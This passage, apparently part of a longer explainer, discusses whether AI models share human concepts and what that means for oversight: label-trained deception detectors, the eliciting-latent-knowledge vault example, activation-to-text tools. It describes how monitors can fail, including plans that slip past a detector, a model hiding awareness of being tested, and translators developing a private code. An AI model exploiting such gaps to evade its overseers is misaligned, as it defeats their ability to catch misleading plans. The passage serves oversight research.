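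Researchers would start with data that nobody selected for its content, such as video from randomly placed cameras, or a physical simulation if the video was too hard to analyse. Before training any networks, they would work out which quantities approximately satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions. They would then train networks of several very different designs until the networks' predictions closely agreed, and use an extraction method that had already recovered at least 95% of planted concepts. The hypothesis predicts that a linear map fitted on half of the data would recover most of those quantities from every trained network on the other half, but not from untrained networks. It also predicts that removing one of these quantities from a network would make its predictions worse.

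If networks that predicted well lacked half of the quantities, the convergence claim would be false for those networks and data. To test the claim of human compatibility, researchers would ask people to divide up the same recordings without giving them a list of categories. If people consistently ignored the quantities that the networks shared, the compatibility claim would be false even though the networks had converged.

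The weak reading allows more than one scheme, so it needs a different test. Researchers could keep training new networks and count the distinct schemes, after allowing for variation between repeated extractions from the same network. If ten networks produced 30 schemes and a hundred produced 35, the number of schemes would look limited, as the weak reading predicts. If a hundred produced 300, with no sign of levelling off, the weak reading would be wrong.

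## What would concepts without human counterparts mean for oversight?

The supervisor of an AI system usually asks about something they already have a word for, such as whether a plan would mislead a customer. To get the answer from the system's activations, they have to find a pattern that corresponds to that word. This works well only if the system sorts plans much as the supervisor does.

### From labels to a detector

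Suppose a company uses a language model to write sales plans and wants to block the misleading ones. Employees read 2,000 plans and label each one "misleading" or "fine". The company then runs the model on every plan and records the activation vector x at one layer when the model reaches the end of the plan. A detector turns the vector into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training sets the weights w and the number b so that p is close to 1 for the plans people called misleading and close to 0 for the others. The company tests the detector on labelled plans that it held back from training. If the detector does well, the company trusts it to judge new plans that nobody reads.

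The labels specify the detector's correct answers only for plans that people have read. On new plans, its answers depend on which pattern it happened to learn in training. The model may have no unit for "misleading", only one for "contains a false statement". The two occur together in nearly all of the labelled plans, so a detector for false statements would pass the test. It would then miss a plan that contains only true statements but mentions a large fee only in a footnote on page 40.

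An alert employee could guess this difference and write test cases for it, because "contains a false statement" is also a human concept. If the model's concept had no human name, nobody would know when it differs from "misleading", or which plans to test.

Small differences matter when a system considers many plans. If the model's concept and the human one differ on 1% of plans, the probability that n independent plans include at least one such case is

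1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63% for 100 plans and over 99% for 500. (Plans from a real search resemble each other, so the figures are only a guide.)

A system can choose such plans far more often than it encounters them. Suppose the detector is 99% accurate but wrongly passes all of these plans, and the system carries out whichever of 100 plans has the highest predicted sales. If the mismatched plans sell no better than the others, the system chooses one about 1% of the time. But misleading customers may well increase sales, and if the mismatched plans always outsell the honest ones, the system chooses one 63% of the time.

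More testing is of limited help. If the detector agrees with people on 300 test plans in a row, we can be about 95% confident that it disagrees with them on fewer than 1% of plans. But for a search over 10,000 plans to have only a 1% chance of including a disagreement, the detector must disagree with people on only about one plan in a million. To be 95% confident of that, people would have to label about three million plans without finding any disagreement. That is rarely practical, so they need some other reason to think that the detector has found the right concept.

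### Pointing a system at a human concept

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth argues that if many kinds of mind converge on the same abstractions, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, we should be able to find those abstractions inside neural networks, given the right mathematics. He adds that people care about things like trees and windows and have little interest in quantum fields. A good theory of abstraction would therefore rule out most of the goals that someone might wrongly attribute to a person.

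Wentworth's most optimistic proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, would use a shared concept to set a system's goal as well as to monitor the system. He assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the system contains a general search process, which can look for ways to reach any goal it is given. Researchers would find this process and the system's internal concept for what they want, such as "what the user intends", then connect the process directly to that concept. Training would no longer have to instil the right goal.

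Wentworth lists several problems with this. Researchers would probably have to write the goal in the system's own concepts, because no single unit would express it. They might also have to repeat the procedure throughout training. He wouldn't want to rely on it for a superintelligent system, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and the target might stop working if the system's concepts changed as it learned. He also concedes that if the natural abstraction hypothesis fails, interpretability could easily fail too.

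A commenter also pointed out that the chess program Stockfish speeds up its search with heuristics that are only good for winning. If we told it to maximize its number of pawns instead, most of that knowledge would be useless. So even a perfect match between a system's concepts and ours might not make the system easy to redirect.

Another reader preferred methods that still work when interpretability is poor. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that the other's activations concern making pathogens, even if nobody could interpret anything else in them. A rough match between the model's concept and the human one is enough to raise that alarm, but setting a goal for a powerful search requires a match that holds in the unusual cases the search will find.

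### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which labels would not pick out the right concept, even though the concept is simple. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the view from a camera so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve.

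Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, so people would approve it. Here the mismatched plans do outrank many of the others. Yet the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show.

The obvious remedy is a reporter, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

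- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, for example, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which description they fit.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

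Both give the same answers in training because people judged all of those cases correctly. If people had made a few mistakes, the human simulator would fit the training data better, since it would copy them. The two differ when the camera footage misleads people, which is when the answer matters most.

In a report published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues call the central difficulty ontology identification, which means finding a map between the variables in an AI's model of the world and those in a human's. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem gives conditions under which such a map exists, but it doesn't show how to find one or guarantee that anyone could compute it.

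Penalizing complicated reporters might favour the translator, since a simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translation may become more complicated. With a big enough predictor, the simulator is simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computation time was more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they found no way to guarantee that this advantage would be large enough.

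They also considered penalizing reporters that wait for the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The translator needs only the diamond's position, which the predictor computes earlier. Their counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, what people will believe is already certain, although the theft hasn't happened yet. A reporter can then save time by answering "yes, it's safe" immediately.

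The diamond's location is an ordinary human concept, so the problem can arise even if people have all the concepts they need. Its difficulty depends on how the model's concepts differ from theirs. A model might represent the world as atoms rather than solid objects, a case Christiano and colleagues consider useful to picture but unlikely. It might instead predict society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy differences, where the model's concepts can't be described as finer or coarser versions of human ones.

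These arguments concern the worst case: Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that real models will produce human simulators. They were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. If the model has one unit that means "diamond in the vault", the translator is a short lookup, and most of their counterexamples become much weaker. The natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to answer whether the model has such a unit.

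### Are values as natural as wings?

Nate Soares, who had worked on the same question at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shared Wentworth's hope but became gloomier after studying Wentworth's research. Soares explains the hope with the example of gas in a box. Any mind that can't track every molecule exactly, even a superintelligent one, needs a concept equivalent to energy to predict how fast a given molecule will be moving a long time from now. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are weaker examples of such concepts.

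Soares didn't think that Wentworth's mathematics supported the step from energy to windows. Like Lang and the other 2023 critics, he complained that a central theorem needed infinitely many variables, while the world contains finitely many windows. He also found a gap that they stressed less. Even if a small hidden variable accounts for everything that distant observations have in common, it doesn't follow that we can reduce each observation to a short summary of its information about that variable. We can summarize heights in a survey with a running mean and variance, but it isn't clear that an equally short summary exists for a photograph of a window. Wentworth's theorem described what follows if such summaries exist, and Soares thought the real problem was explaining why they exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

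A concept could be natural in Wentworth's sense and still be hard to detect, because a detector has to get its answer from a limited set of activations by a fairly simple calculation.

Soares guesses that if we loosen the definition of natural abstractions enough to include windows, there are a great many of them, and a mind's design, training and goals determine which ones it uses. This is close to the weak reading of the hypothesis. For an overseer, it could be nearly as bad as no convergence at all, because the model's concepts would reflect real structure in the world that people might never have had reason to notice.

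The disagreement is sharpest about values. Wentworth claims that the things people value, such as trees or other people, are natural abstractions. He once gave about a 70% probability that both this claim and the natural abstraction hypothesis are true, and later raised it to at least 85%. He doesn't claim this about human values themselves. He thinks, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than "human values" as a whole, and accepts that they may be natural only in a world full of human minds.

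In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky's own answer is less absolute. He wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons in an AI system. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand". How easy something is to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI system might have no general notion of effort.

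Wentworth later agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. He thought it might still need the concept to predict people, but he wasn't sure. He also said he would first want a powerful system to do science and engineering, which he said need few such concepts.

Both sides expect a fair amount of agreement about concepts like birds and wings, the kind researchers have mostly tested. They disagree about concepts like "misleading", which depends on what a reader will come to believe. A model that predicts people well probably has some concept of what they would call misleading, but that is the human simulator's concept. It fits the labels perfectly and fails when a plan is so misleading that nobody notices.

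Wentworth suggests in the AXRP interview that we can recognize a word with no natural abstraction behind it because people who use it keep confusing each other. The word "misleading" causes less confusion than that. People agree on clear cases and argue about borderline ones, as they might about whether a whale is a fish. Wentworth points out that a concept can have a well-defined centre without a sharp edge. This is good enough for conversation, but less reassuring when a system searches thousands of plans and gains something from every one that falls just outside the concept.

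### New words for what models represent

If some of a model's concepts have no human name, people could name them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. They think a new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to carry precise information. The parts that people named in Wong and colleagues' drawing experiment were a similar compromise between generality and specificity.

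In one demonstration, a language model learned one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied. This shows that a coined word can give someone more precise control over a model. It doesn't show that people can learn a concept they lacked, because they already understand length and variety.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up from later in 2025, comes closer to the harder problem. The researchers added a vector for each new word and trained only those vectors. They then asked the model to explain each word, and tested the explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that seem unrelated to the concept but affect the model in a similar way.

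That finding should concern anyone who relies on a model's explanations, because an explanation can pass the test by working on the model and still mislead a person who reads it. A coined word needs a second test, in which people learn it from examples and then predict which new cases it covers. DisParQ's visual concepts did fairly well on a simple version of this second test.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

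In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the new-word proposal, calls the knowledge that machines have and people lack "M minus H". Kim's example is move 37, which surprised experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. Kim argues that people could benefit from learning the reasons behind such moves, in medicine and science as well as in games. Kim also argues that it would be a mistake to put this off and study only the concepts machines share with people.

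In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it can't have inherited its concepts from human data. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept a direction only if another network could learn the concept from example positions and the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

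Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

This is encouraging evidence that people can learn at least some concepts from a machine that had no human teachers. But four players are a small sample, and practice with this kind of puzzle could account for part of the improvement. The selection also favoured teachable concepts, so we can't infer how many of AlphaZero's concepts a grandmaster could learn. And a player can improve without acquiring quite the same concept as AlphaZero. That is fine in chess, where a better move is useful whatever the reason for it, but a safety inspector who had learned nearly the right concept would have the same problem as the detector that was right 99% of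 the time.

### Making models more like people

Researchers can also change the model. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in Nature in 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices in the odd-one-out task. They used it to produce far more judgments than people could provide, then trained existing vision models on those judgments. The new models matched people's judgments more closely on both broad and fine distinctions, and their uncertainty was closer to people's. They also generalized better on other tasks, including ones with unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

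If human similarity judgments were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect learning them to improve a model's performance elsewhere, so the improvement gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support. It fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that most models trained this way also became more like other models.

It is less clear how much such training would help an overseer. The judgments concern how similar pictures look, and we can't assume that a model trained on them would acquire a human concept of deception. The training rewards agreement with people on the cases they judged, but it doesn't require the model to give up its other concepts, which could still affect its behavior in cases where nobody has compared it with people. Once researchers have trained a model to match human judgments, a good match on similar judgments is little evidence of how the model works in general.

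### Translating activations into text

People can't label a concept they don't have, so some newer tools describe activations without a fixed list of concepts. *LatentQA* introduced a decoder, a language model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. It learns from activations paired with questions and answers that the researchers generated, so it is much like the reporter in the vault. With both, we can't be sure what they will answer when the training examples are no guide.

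Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labelled answers altogether. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy turns an activation vector x into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector:

x → description → x′

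Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction x′ close to the original activation x. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation represents, so the researchers can't check a description directly. They count one as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The training doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be readable or true, but they became more informative as it progressed in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped uncover cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents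 using other methods at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

Anthropic has since moved further in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how models work, built up from interpretable components. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

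One reason for the change is that newer models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers who read only what a model writes will therefore miss more. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, but the team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

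### When no word fits

The published successes involve things that people can already describe, such as a user's job or the suspicion that a conversation is a test. This is partly unavoidable, because an investigator who reads a description of something unfamiliar may not recognize it as a discovery and would have trouble confirming it with another method.

A missing word need not prevent oversight, because a description can be as long as necessary. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features have no English name, but one sentence can explain them. The danger is that a translator will instead choose a short, familiar word such as "grass", which omits the feature's dependence on a rabbit being in the image.

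Reconstruction discourages this kind of mistake only if the missing information makes up a large part of the vector. In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a complicated feature explained about 5% of the variation in a layer, although the network computed it perfectly. A description that left out only this feature would still account for about 95% of the variation. The translator could therefore drop the concepts that are hardest to put into words with little change in the reconstruction score.

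Conversely, because the two copies learn together, they could settle on a private code in which, say, an odd adjective stands for something that has no name. The reconstruction would then be accurate, but a person reading the description would take the adjective at face value. The machine-only synonyms show that words can affect a model in ways people wouldn't expect. To look for a code, someone could paraphrase the description. If the reconstruction gets much worse, some of the information was in the wording.

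The Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, depends more directly on vocabulary. It measures how small changes to the activations at one layer affect later layers, averages this over many positions in text, and uses the result to read out the concepts at that layer as words or pieces of words. A concept that matches no word or piece of a word can appear only as a set of approximate matches. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarizes the main finding as a small "workspace" of concepts that can be put into words, which carries the model's multi-step reasoning, alongside other processing that is more automatic. This helps oversight if dangerous plans require multi-step reasoning. It also suggests that concepts without names might be in the automatic processing, where the lens reveals less.

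Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters, handles each cluster separately, and mostly discards those that give poor readouts. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. As far as anyone knows, poor readouts usually come from noise, but they might also come from a cluster in which the model was using concepts without names. A method that selects for readable results would discard that cluster too.

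Researchers can test whether a text description of an activation leaves out anything important, even if they can't name what is missing. They can replace the original activation with one rebuilt from the description and let the model continue. If the model makes the same choices, the description probably contained what mattered for them. If the model changes a plan it was about to carry out, the description was missing something that affected the plan. An overseer could then hold the plan back, even if nobody could yet explain what the missing part represents.
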